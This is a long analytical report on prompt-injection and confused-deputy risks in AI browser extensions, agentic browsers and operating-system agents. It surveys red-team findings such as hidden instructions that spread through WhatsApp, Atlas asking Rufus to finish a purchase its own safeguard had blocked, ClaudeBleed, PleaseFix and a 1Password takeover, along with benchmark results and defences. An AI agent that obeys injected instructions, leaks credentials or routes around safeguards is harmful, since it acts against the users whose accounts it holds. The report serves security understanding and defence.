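An agent's speed gives its user fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. A person who obeyed the Reddit comment would have had to look up an email address, start a second sign-in, find the code and publish it under a stranger's comment. Most people would probably stop before the last step. Comet did all of this after one click. An agent also reads far more than its user would. Someone choosing a hotel might skim a few reviews, while an agent comparing twenty hotels could read hundreds, and only one would need to contain malicious instructions.

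Attackers also gain when many people use the same model. The security company Guardio, which tested agents on fake shops and phishing pages, argues in *Scamlexity* that a trick that works on one model could compromise millions of users at once. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because a developer can update it for everyone, while no one can retrain every employee who might pay a false invoice.

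Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that agents are open to "attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". His study did not test people, so it cannot show how much more often agents fail than people do on the same visible text. The case that agents create a new danger is stronger for hidden text and long sequences of actions, because there it does not depend on whether people or models are easier to fool.

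### Demonstrations and attacks on real users

The attacks described so far were tests, and researchers continued to find new ones in 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of AI browsers including Atlas and Comet. In August, Zenity presented more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

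Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one of Zenity's attacks on Atlas. A researcher asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions to open WhatsApp in the user's session and message every contact. Each message was a request to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread to anyone whose agent signed up.

In a separate test on Amazon, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did so without any injected text. The request appeared to come from a signed-in customer. A safeguard in one agent therefore has limited value if that agent can ask another to take the blocked step.

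Gulf News reports that Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the products, while SC Media names Chrome with Gemini. SC Media also reports that Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity had reported to it. The others could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to its other browsing features.

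For browser agents, evidence from outside the laboratory consists largely of instructions that people have left on public websites. The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 affected real users, but they went through Meta's support assistant, not a browser agent. Google searched for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the archive at 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The security company Forcepoint published its own report on these instructions in the same week of April 2026.

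SecurityWeek reports that Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, text meant to improve a site's search ranking, helpful guidance for agents, and malicious instructions. Some of the malicious instructions told an agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying this simple attack was unlikely to succeed. Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and they did not use the more advanced techniques that researchers had published.

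These findings show that people are trying to influence agents on the open web, but not that any agent followed the malicious instructions. The search could also have missed successful attacks, because it looked for patterns that Google already knew and left out social media. Emails, calendar invitations and direct messages, which carried several of the demonstrated attacks, are not in a public archive.

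## What changes when the agent is part of the operating system

An operating-system agent can act on far more than websites, so instructions from a web page can mislead it into causing damage in a program that has nothing to do with the web.

### How the agent sees and acts

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Linux computer. At each step the model receives a screenshot and replies with a short piece of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. The software can also send it the accessibility tree, a structured list of the windows, buttons and text on the screen. Operating systems provide this list mainly for assistive tools, such as screen readers that read windows aloud to blind users.

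Some agents have more direct routes. They can open files without displaying them, or read notifications, which often contain the text of a new message. They can also use links that an application's developer has built for them, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. These connectors use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, and Windows keeps a register of the connectors on each device.

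A connector request names an action, such as sending a message, so software can compare it with a rule. A click contains only a position on the screen. Seip and colleagues point out that a click looks harmless by itself and that its effect depends on the button under the pointer. The screen also shows an application's own menus beside text from strangers, and nothing in the image reliably distinguishes them. The accessibility tree could help separate them, but web pages can hide elements from it or change their position in it, and it omits some visible regions.

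### Why separation between applications fails

Operating systems, especially on phones, keep each application's data away from the others. Computer Weekly's *AI for Good* reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, gave an example at a United Nations summit in 2025: Signal cannot read the data in a user's calendar.

An agent with access to the screen can open the calendar and the messenger as the user would and read what they display, without access to either application's storage. The operating system checks only whether the agent may read the screen and click. Some products ask the user to choose which applications the agent may use, but the underlying permissions often cover every window, which makes them a form of ambient authority. The browser has a similar gap, because an agent can move text between tabs without triggering the same-origin policy.

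Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, shows how far such permissions can reach. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that Muse unexpectedly reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had not knowingly connected Signal to Muse. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read the text of Signal messages from notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot permissions granted during its initial setup to go to Signal, take screenshots of the chats and extract the text. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

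Nobody attacked Muse in these tests. The testers asked it to read the messages, so it was not a confused deputy. But if it had read them because of instructions in a stranger's text, it would have had the same permissions.

### Signal's argument

Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, made their case at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, in late 2025. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* has a transcript of the talk.

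Signal's end-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so neither Signal nor anyone on the network can read it in between. The recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, so an agent that reads the screen gets ordinary text without breaking the encryption. The agent may then send that text to a company's servers, where the most capable models run, taking the message off the devices on which Signal intended it to stay.

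Their main example is Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the text into a searchable database. A user could ask it for the Korean restaurant that Alice mentioned last week. To answer, Recall must already have stored that conversation, along with everything else on the screen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports Signal's warning that the database could keep even disappearing messages indefinitely. After heavy criticism, Microsoft delayed Recall, made it optional and put it behind a biometric check. Tiwari argues that malware could still extract the data once the user has signed in. Recall is not an agent, because it does not act on what it records, but an agent needs much the same view of the screen.

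Tiwari also describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used an email the recipient did not have to open. When the user asked for a summary of unread mail, instructions in the email could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. Copilot is another confused deputy, but it can read the attacker's instructions without visiting a web page.

At Davos in January 2026, Whittaker said that Signal's encryption "no longer matters if all you have to do is hijack this context window", according to Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026). The context window is the input a model can process at one time. Her statement goes too far, because encryption still keeps out anyone who taps the network or breaks into Signal's servers. An attacker would instead have to mislead individual users' agents, although one message sent to many people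 might mislead many of them at once.

### Whether agents need "root" access

Root is the administrator account on Unix-like systems, with control over nearly everything on the machine. According to Computer Weekly, Whittaker claims that agents need pervasive root-level access to work without the user. She also spoke of root permissions at Davos.

This is not literally true of the products described so far. Muse could read Signal with notification, accessibility and screenshot permissions, none of which makes a program an administrator. ChatGPT's desktop app needs two permissions of the same kind on a Mac. Windows gives Copilot Actions a standard account, and one of Microsoft's stated principles is that an agent must never have more rights than the user who starts it.

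Whittaker's argument doesn't depend on the agent having root access, because the user's own permissions are enough to read the user's messages. On a computer with one user, those permissions also cover most of the files worth stealing. Root access would also let the agent change the system itself and switch off its protections.

Her claim is stronger for agents made by the operating system's developer. Apple and Google decide what Siri AI and Gemini can access on their systems, and Signal depends on the controls those companies offer. Blocking Muse from reading Signal on an iPhone does not also block Siri.

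### The makers' reply and Signal's block

Meta replied that agents have to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that Muse can reach other applications only through permissions users explicitly grant. Google said that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* partly supports the companies, reporting that Muse did not break through any barrier in the tests and used only access the user had given it.

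Someone who lets an agent read notifications so that it can track a delivery may not expect it to read their sister's Signal messages too, because the permission doesn't mention Signal. The sister, who wrote those messages, has not agreed to let the agent read them.

In October 2026 Apple said that some developers had used Full Disk Access, a broad macOS permission for reading files, in ways that could put users at risk, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. On November 16 it released a test version of macOS 27.3 that separates accessibility access from broader control of the device. Kahawatungu's *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*, a copy of a Reuters story, reports that the change closed the route Muse had used, but that Apple also added permissions for agents with similar abilities, along with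 more warnings. Permissions users had already granted stay in effect, so the change may make little difference to people who set up Muse earlier.

Signal announced its own protections four days later. They differ by system, as Infosecurity Magazine and the 2025 talk describe:

| System | What Signal does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Android | Turns on screen security when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen | Depends on detecting the assistant |
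| iOS 27 | Prevents screenshots and offers a setting called "Block Siri AI" | The user can turn it off |
| Windows 11 | Has blocked screenshots by default since 2025 | Interferes with screen sharing and screen readers |
| macOS 27 | Advises users to add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps | Signal has no dependable way to stop screenshots |

Klosowski's *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) calls Signal's update, which restricts screenshots, a useful new barrier. Signal itself calls its protections "incomplete" (*Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*, The Korea Times, 2026). For example, blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from reading data already stored on the device.

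The Windows block relies on the setting that stops viewers from recording copy-protected video, such as films on Netflix. Tiwari said it was the only option Microsoft's documentation offered, and that it makes Signal harder to use with screen readers such as NVDA. It is difficult to block agents without also blocking the screen readers that disabled users rely on, because both need to read what is in the window.

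Signal therefore wants a documented way for an application to exclude agents from its screen, files and notifications without breaking other functions. In the 2025 talk, Whittaker went further and asked that agents stay out of every application unless its developer has opted in. This would protect a messenger or a health portal whose developer had never heard of a new agent. It would also let developers make a decision that users may want to make themselves. For example, a shop could block an assistant for comparing prices. Signal's current block avoids this problem by letting the user switch it off.

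### Agent accounts and workspaces in Windows

Microsoft's design for Copilot Actions restricts the agent instead of hiding particular applications from it. The published description covers the preview as of December 2025. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Each agent then gets its own account and a workspace, which is a separate Windows session where it works while the user continues on the ordinary desktop. Windows limits what the agent can see of the user's activity. The workspace uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer. Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that the company has committed to defend.

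A separate account lets Windows apply its access control lists to the agent. Permission for one agent to open a folder does not extend to other agents. An agent cannot open files elsewhere in the user's profile unless the user shares them.

Other parts of the design are less strict. By default, an agent can use any application installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the computer. For the six personal folders, which include Documents and Downloads, the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow". The user makes this choice separately for each agent, but it applies to all six folders together.

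Suppose a user gives the agent access to Downloads and Documents and asks it to sort Downloads. One file there, from a stranger, contains an instruction to email last year's tax return, which is in Documents. The access control lists let the agent read both files. The licence Tymshare gave its compiler was too broad in the same way. If the tax return were in a folder the user had not shared, Windows would block the agent from opening it.

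Microsoft warns that injected instructions could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. It requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted digital signature so that it can revoke bad agents. The signature identifies an agent's maker but doesn't prevent the agent from following injected instructions.

The preview does not fully meet Microsoft's goals. Microsoft wants users to approve every query for their data and every action, but Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive steps, and it stops requesting access to folders once a user chooses "allow always". Microsoft also wants privileges to be specific and limited in time, but "allow always" covers six folders with no stated expiry.

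### Tests that cross from the web to the desktop

Researchers began to measure these attacks systematically in 2025. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 150 desktop tasks covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the models' own unsafe behaviour. All the models tested, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were relatively vulnerable to fixed prompt injections.

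*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) studies attacks that start on a website and do their damage on the user's computer. Its test environment connects a Linux desktop to working copies of a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat service. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install a program by following advice on the forum. The attacker, who can write only where any member could, posts a comment claiming that the installation first requires another step, such as deleting a system folder, stopping a service or copying a private file to the forum. The study combines nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals, each in four combinations of wording, for a total of 864 cases.

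In the main test, each agent started on the page with the injection and had three attempts at each case. The attack succeeded at least once in 66% of cases with GPT-4o, 43% with the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8% with OpenAI's Operator. Operator's low figure depended on its requests for confirmation. The figure rose to 31% when the researchers simulated an inattentive user who let the agent proceed.

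Deleting a file was easier for the agents than stealing one. No agent completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing service, although most tried in more than 40% of cases. Some of their apparent safety therefore came from a lack of skill, and a more capable agent could be more dangerous.

A later test with newer models partly confirmed this. The agents had to find the injected page themselves in 50 cases. The attacks succeeded in 50% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83% against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the injection in 25 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25. Greater skill increased the danger until the model also became better at noticing attacks. The rates would probably be lower across all 864 cases, because the researchers had picked these 50 for attacks that had worked especially well.

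In October 2026, Seip and colleagues published results for more recent models. They adapted 65 of the RedTeamCUA cases and removed clues that revealed the test setting. Without an added defence, attacks succeeded in 38.5% of cases against an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna, which attempted each case once, and in 46.2% against one built on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that attempted each case three times.

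In another 78 test cases, the attacker changes one detail of the user's task instead of adding a new task. For example, the user might ask the agent to send a report, and the attacker supplies the recipient by emailing from an address that closely resembles a colleague's. These attacks are hard to detect because the user did ask the agent to send a report. They succeeded in 38.5% of cases with GPT-5.6-Luna and 43.6% with Qwen.

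Claude Opus 5 did much better in a small check of ten difficult cases, run through Anthropic's service with its safety filters on. It resisted every attack and completed every ordinary task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time by sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. The Opus 5 result is encouraging, but with only ten cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

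A real attacker can also revise a message that fails. *SIR* (2026) presents a program that analyses failed attacks and writes new ones. Its attacks succeeded more often than RedTeamCUA's fixed injections against all three agents tested, so a good score on fixed attacks may overstate an agent's safety.

### More to reach, less to stop it

Many of the harmful actions in these tests have no close equivalent in a browser. A webmail provider may be able to restore a deleted message, but no provider has a copy of a file that exists only on the user's disk. A desktop agent can also stop security services or install software that keeps running after the task ends.

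A website can refuse an agent's request. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and various financial institutions are setting up barriers against unauthorised AI bots. Signal on a Mac, however, receives no request when another program takes a screenshot of its window. If the agent clicks "Delete" in an application, the application may be unable to tell reliably whether the agent or the user clicked.

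An agent in the operating system can also make it harder to establish afterwards who did what. A web service keeps its own log of requests, which an agent on the user's computer normally can't reach, but a local program may record the agent's actions as the user's or not record them at all. During a conversation about fishing, Muse gave a Meta employee what it presented as the balances of two bank accounts. Reuters could not determine whether the figures belonged to other people or the model had invented them, which is Meta's explanation for many such reports.

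Whittaker has asked for a log that any user could understand, with entries such as "agent captured screen". Microsoft wants agents to produce logs that Windows can check for tampering, and running agents under separate accounts already helps distinguish their actions from the user's.

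## Why a browser extension above the operating system is still a risk

An agent in a browser extension is generally less of a risk to the user's device than an operating-system agent, because it works inside the browser and normally cannot delete files from the disk or read another program's window. This safety advantage is much smaller for the user's accounts.

### What an extension normally cannot do

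The browser's sandbox separates an extension's code from the rest of the computer. An extension normally cannot start other programs or click in their windows, and in Chrome it can read files on the disk only if the user turns on a setting for that extension. In the RedTeamCUA tests, an agent running in an extension would usually have been unable to delete the files, even if it had followed the instructions in the forum comments.

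An extension also has to declare its permissions. Chrome shows the most far-reaching ones before installation, and a company can use the list to decide which extensions its staff may install. The user can remove most extensions in a few seconds.

An extension can communicate with a program outside the sandbox through native messaging, but the program has to be on the computer and registered with the browser. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* reports that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac application, registers such a helper program for seven browsers without asking, even ones that are not installed. The helper runs with the user's permissions and stays inactive until one of three named extensions calls it.

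The author calls this spyware but does not claim that anyone has misused the helper. He warns that an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could run code outside the sandbox. The possible harm depends on which commands the helper accepts. His discovery shows that a user can't judge an extension's reach from the browser alone, because another application may have extended that reach.

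### What the sandbox leaves within reach

A sandbox limits what code can do to the device. Many people's mail, documents, payments and source code are on other companies' servers, and the browser reaches them through logged-in sessions. An extension with access to those sites can use the sessions without leaving the sandbox.

Zenity Labs, Zenity's research arm, analysed Anthropic's extension soon after its wider release in December 2025. Its analysis, *Claude in Chrome*, points out that the agent is always signed in wherever the user is, and that no setting changes this. If the user is signed in to the relevant accounts, a misled agent could stop all of a company's virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service or empty its database tables. Zenity Labs compares this to the Unix command that deletes everything on a disk.

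The sandbox's protection therefore depends on where people store their valuable data. If a photographer's only copies of their photos are on a laptop, the sandbox helps a great deal because the agent cannot open them. It does much less for an accountant who keeps clients' records in a Google Drive folder, because a manipulated extension could share the whole folder with a stranger.

The layer an agent runs in also does not reliably show how much authority it has. A desktop agent that runs under the user's own account can usually open the browser and use the same sessions as an extension, so it has access to more than the extension does. But Copilot Actions has its own Windows account, which cannot open the user's browser cookies because they are stored in the user's profile, unless the user shares it. With permission, Copilot Actions could therefore read the user's Documents folder, which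 an extension normally cannot. It would have to sign in separately to read the user's webmail, though, while an extension in the user's browser could use the existing session.

### The parts of an extension agent

Claude in Chrome has four main parts. The user types a task into a side panel and follows the agent's progress there. A background worker, a script with no visible page, keeps track of the task and directs the other parts. Content scripts, which the extension inserts into web pages, read the pages and carry out clicks and typing. A connection to Anthropic's servers sends page content to the model and returns the actions the model chooses.

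Zenity Labs treats each part as a separate trust boundary, because at each one the extension accepts something that an attacker may have influenced. Suppose the user asks for a summary of unread mail:

- The worker receives the request and assumes that it came from the user.
- A content script collects the messages, which strangers wrote. The extension relies on the model to treat them as material to summarise and not as instructions.
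- The model returns actions, and the worker relies on them to serve the user's request.
- The panel may show a plan for approval, and the user relies on the agent to keep to it. In one test, Claude went on to Wikipedia after the user had approved a plan that did not mention it.

Indirect prompt injection attacks the second assumption, which developers try to strengthen by training the model. The first assumption depends on ordinary code, so even a model that recognised every injected instruction would not make it safer.

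The analysis also found tools meant for web developers, including one that lets Claude run JavaScript in whatever page is open. An attacker who misleads the agent may therefore get a script to run inside another site's page, with the user signed in, which makes Trail of Bits' comparison of prompt injection to cross-site scripting nearly literal.

Another tool lists the requests a page makes to servers. Zenity Labs warns that it could reveal sign-in tokens and session identifiers. The tool leaves out headers, which carry cookies, and message contents, so the risk is mainly to sites that put such secrets in web addresses.

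### A trusted site and an unknown sender

Claude in Chrome accepts some messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website, so that the site can start tasks in the extension. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that the extension checked which site a message came from but not which program had sent it. Chrome lets an extension run scripts in a website's pages, and messages from those scripts appear to come from the site. Another extension could therefore give Claude instructions as if they were the user's, a flaw LayerX named ClaudeBleed.

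In its demonstrations, LayerX got Claude to share a file from Google Drive with an outsider, send an email in the user's name and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy, and the case fits the definition well. The other extension had no right to the user's mail or code, but Claude could reach both through the user's sessions, and it acted on targets the other extension had chosen. As at Tymshare, the party without the right asked the deputy directly instead of leaving text for it to find.

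The attacking extension needed no special permissions, according to LayerX. It did have to be able to run a script on claude.ai, and The Hacker News (2026) advises users to review every extension that can read or change data on that site. Before the attack, though, that review would have shown, at most, that an extension had access to one chat site, with no mention of Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub. A permission list doesn't cover what an extension can get another extension to do. This weakens one of the main arguments for putting an agent in an extension, because a company that approves extensions by their permissions could approve the attacker's.

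*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes ShadowPrompt, an earlier flaw caused by similar misplaced trust and disclosed in March 2026. Claude's extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted a vulnerable CAPTCHA component from another company. As a result, any website could send prompts to Claude as though the user had typed them. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41 of the extension.

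### Anthropic's response and the state of the fix

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the code that accepted the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code and added an approval step for sensitive actions. LayerX found that the step did not protect users who had set Claude to act without asking. Even for other users, an attacker could open a session without the approval step.

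Anthropic also limited outside callers, which could previously send Claude any text, to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. This was a substantial improvement because another extension could no longer write its own instruction to share a file. But as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out, the change did not restrict who could request those tasks.

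Another security company, Manifold Security, found that other extensions could still start the nine tasks. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 in July and confirmed this. In the default mode at that time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned approval off, the task ran immediately. The choice of model made no difference because the fault was in the extension's code.

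Anthropic closed Manifold's report because an earlier report, which it described as "open pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying problem. By July 14, Anthropic had not responded publicly to Manifold's findings. In September, Borah, of the security company Akto, wrote that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were both closed. But the only ClaudeBleed fix he names is the partial one in version 1.0.70, so his article is weak evidence that Anthropic has since repaired the underlying fault.

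The fault looks repairable because, unlike prompt injection, it is a problem programmers know how to solve. LayerX recommends that the extension verify who sent each message and accept messages only from extensions it has reason to trust.

Before any of these flaws became public, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, 2025). A better check on the sender would stop ClaudeBleed, so ClaudeBleed does not show that the whole idea is flawed. Borah's argument gives Willison more support, because it separates bugs, which a company can fix, from the authority an agent carries while it works, which no fix removes. Even without ClaudeBleed, Claude would still read strangers' emails in a browser signed in to the user's bank and work accounts.

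### Imitation side panels

The side panel is also where the user learns what the agent has found and done. In October 2025 the security company SquareX showed that a malicious extension could draw a copy of the panel in a web page. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three tests with an imitation of Comet's panel, in which the answers came from a model the researchers controlled:

- A user asked how to sell cryptocurrency on the exchange Binance. The reply contained a link to a false sign-in page, which collected the password.
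- A user asked for file-sharing sites. The panel recommended one that requested full access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive.
- A user asked how to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac. The instructions were correct except for one command, which gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran it.

In these tests, a program poses as the agent to the user, who then does the harm with full authority over the accounts and the computer. The agent takes no part, so it is not a confused deputy as it is in ClaudeBleed, where a program poses as the user to the agent. The third test also shows a limit of the sandbox, which kept the extension from running a command on the Mac but could not keep it from persuading a person to run one.

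The malicious extension needed permission to change web pages and store data. SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack* notes that an attacker could disguise it as a password manager or an AI tool, which users would expect to need such access. SquareX reported the attack to Perplexity but received no reply before publishing. It also demonstrated the attack on Atlas and considers Edge, Brave and Firefox susceptible, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing*.

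SquareX sells protection against malicious extensions, and its tests do not measure how many people would believe a fake panel. An extension with these permissions could also imitate a bank's page, so the basic danger existed before AI agents. The panel adds to it because people ask the panel for instructions and expect to follow them.

### From a calendar invitation to local files

In March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of attacks called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which a false error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their computer. In PleaseFix, it is the agent that follows the instructions. The two attacks Zenity described in detail were on Comet, which is a full browser, so not all of the attacks apply to extensions.

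Both attacks began with a calendar invitation. In the first, the user received what looked like an invitation to a job interview and asked Comet to accept it. Text further down in the invitation led the agent to an outside website, where instructions directed it to the files on the user's computer. The agent looked through folders, opened a file of invented credentials the researchers had planted, and sent the contents to their server. When the agent worked in the background, the user saw no warning. In another run, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data.

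Ordinary browsers can also display local files. The first part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that people accept this because the browser opens such a file only when the user asks. Comet's agent had the same ability but decided for itself when a task required opening a file. The page sandbox gave no protection because the agent, not a web page, opened the file using the browser's own access to the disk.

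Zenity reported this in October 2025, and Perplexity treated it as critical. Perplexity fixed it with a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent, but not the user, from opening local files, whatever the model decides. Zenity found a way around the first version in January 2026 and confirmed in February that a second version worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* has since described another bypass. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says that PleaseFix is not a bug but an inherent weakness of agents. The first attack only partly supports his claim, because ordinary code can block an agent's access to the disk, although programmers have to find every route to it.

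### The password manager

The second part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on a user who had installed the extension for the password manager 1Password in Comet and unlocked it. In the tested configuration, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to 1Password's website.

After a similar invitation, Comet's agent opened the website, displayed a stored password and sent it to the researchers. In a longer version of the attack, it changed the password for the whole 1Password account and collected the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires on any new device. The researchers then had everything they needed to take over the account.

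1Password designed the Secret Key to stop an outsider who has stolen or guessed a password, not an agent working inside the user's session. A second factor would have prevented the researchers from signing in to the account afterwards, but the agent could still have sent them the stored passwords. Keeping passwords away from the model during sign-in does not help if the agent can open the vault's website and display them there.

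1Password regards the problem as a risk of AI browsers rather than a flaw in its own product. It added settings that turn off the automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills a password. Zenity Labs says the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but users have to turn them on. Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, and customers can now disable the agent on chosen sites.

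### What applies to extensions

The attack on local files does not directly apply to an ordinary Chrome extension, which needs the user's permission to open them. Comet's own agent is also an extension, but it has privileges that its user never granted. An agent's reach therefore depends more on its permissions than on whether it is an extension.

The password-manager attack carries over more easily because it depends on a signed-in website and an unlocked password manager, and a browser with an added agent can have both. Zenity did not test Claude in Chrome on 1Password, but in August 2026 it published a similar attack that used the extension against other accounts. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the user only had to ask Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The attack copied the user's inbox, could share every file in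 their Google Drive, and took over accounts at Slack and X. According to Zenity, it worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

Zenity reported these findings in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies often use for reports they do not plan to treat as vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek described the problems as still unpatched in August. The findings are the most direct evidence that a higher layer does not necessarily mean a lower risk, because the agent never needed to leave the browser.

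Zenity's August research found another way from the browser to the device. Some programs, especially developer tools, display their controls as a web page meant for use on the same computer. Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their browser agents away from such pages, but Zenity got past both blocks. Microsoft's agent in Edge corrupted a database through one of these pages. Gemini in Chrome reached a programming notebook, a page that runs whatever code the user enters, and gave the researchers control of the machine.

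The sandbox could not prevent this, because the notebook was already running outside it and accepted commands from the browser. The attack requires such a program to be running, so it probably threatens software developers more than most people. Zenity demonstrated it only with agents built into a browser. An extension with access to every website might be able to open the same pages, depending on its own restrictions and the browser's.

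### Extensions, browsers and operating systems compared

The table describes typical products. An extension that can use only one website has less authority than the typical extension in the table, and a desktop agent with its own account may have no access to the user's sessions.

| | Browser extension | Agent built into a browser | Operating-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Signed-in websites that its permissions cover, sometimes including a password manager's site. Local files only with an extra permission or a helper program | The same kinds of site, and sometimes browsing history, local files and local programs that have a web page | Files and applications that its account and permissions cover, often including the browser and its sessions |
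| What can direct it | The user, text in pages and emails, and other extensions if it does not check who sent a message | The user and text in pages, emails and calendar invitations | The user and text in any window, file or notification it reads |
| What can stop it | Limits on its permissions and sites, a company's ban on the extension, or removal by the user | Rules in the browser's code, such as Comet's block on local files, and settings that disable the agent on chosen sites | A separate account, file permissions, controls on screen access, and applications that block screenshots |

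## Training, filters and approval prompts

Permissions limit what an agent can do once an attacker has misled it. Developers also try to stop the attack earlier by training models to ignore instructions in web pages, marking text that comes from outsiders, scanning pages with a second model, and having the agent ask the user before it does anything risky. Each of these defences works only if a model or a person detects that something is wrong.

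### Training a model and marking its input

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist injections. In this method, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, Claude works with simulated web content that contains injections. It receives a reward when it identifies them and refuses to comply, even if they look authoritative or urgent.

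OpenAI teaches its models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come before the user's, and text in an email or web page should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to produce attacks for training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The models that train against it must also keep completing legitimate tasks, so that they don't become safe merely by refusing everything.

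Training makes a model less likely to follow instructions on a web page but cannot guarantee that it won't, which is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable".

Marking takes little work because the developer only has to change the input that the framework sends, not the model itself. Spotlighting puts markers around part of the input so that the model can distinguish the user's words from someone else's. Microsoft and Google both use it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the page text to keep the model focused on it.

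### Filters on pages and actions

A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, here harmless and suspicious. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that Google runs classifiers over search results, web pages, emails and files before Gemini's planner receives them. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's input for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. If a classifier finds a likely attack, the software steers what Claude does next.

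A second filter can check the agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its coding agent Claude Code, scans incoming text and also blocks potentially dangerous actions, including those in a browser. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both, but the misses may well be related. For example, a sentence that reads like an ordinary company rule can look harmless to the first filter, and the resulting action can look like part of the job to the second.

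Filters also raise false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, an agent that reads 200 such pages to compare hotels will trigger two false alarms on average. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Google adds fixed rules about which addresses Gemini can open because, in its words, "no detector catches every injection attempt".

### What the developers have measured

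Anthropic published early figures when it began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when Claude acted without asking the user, and 11.2% of the time after Anthropic added mitigations. Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate".

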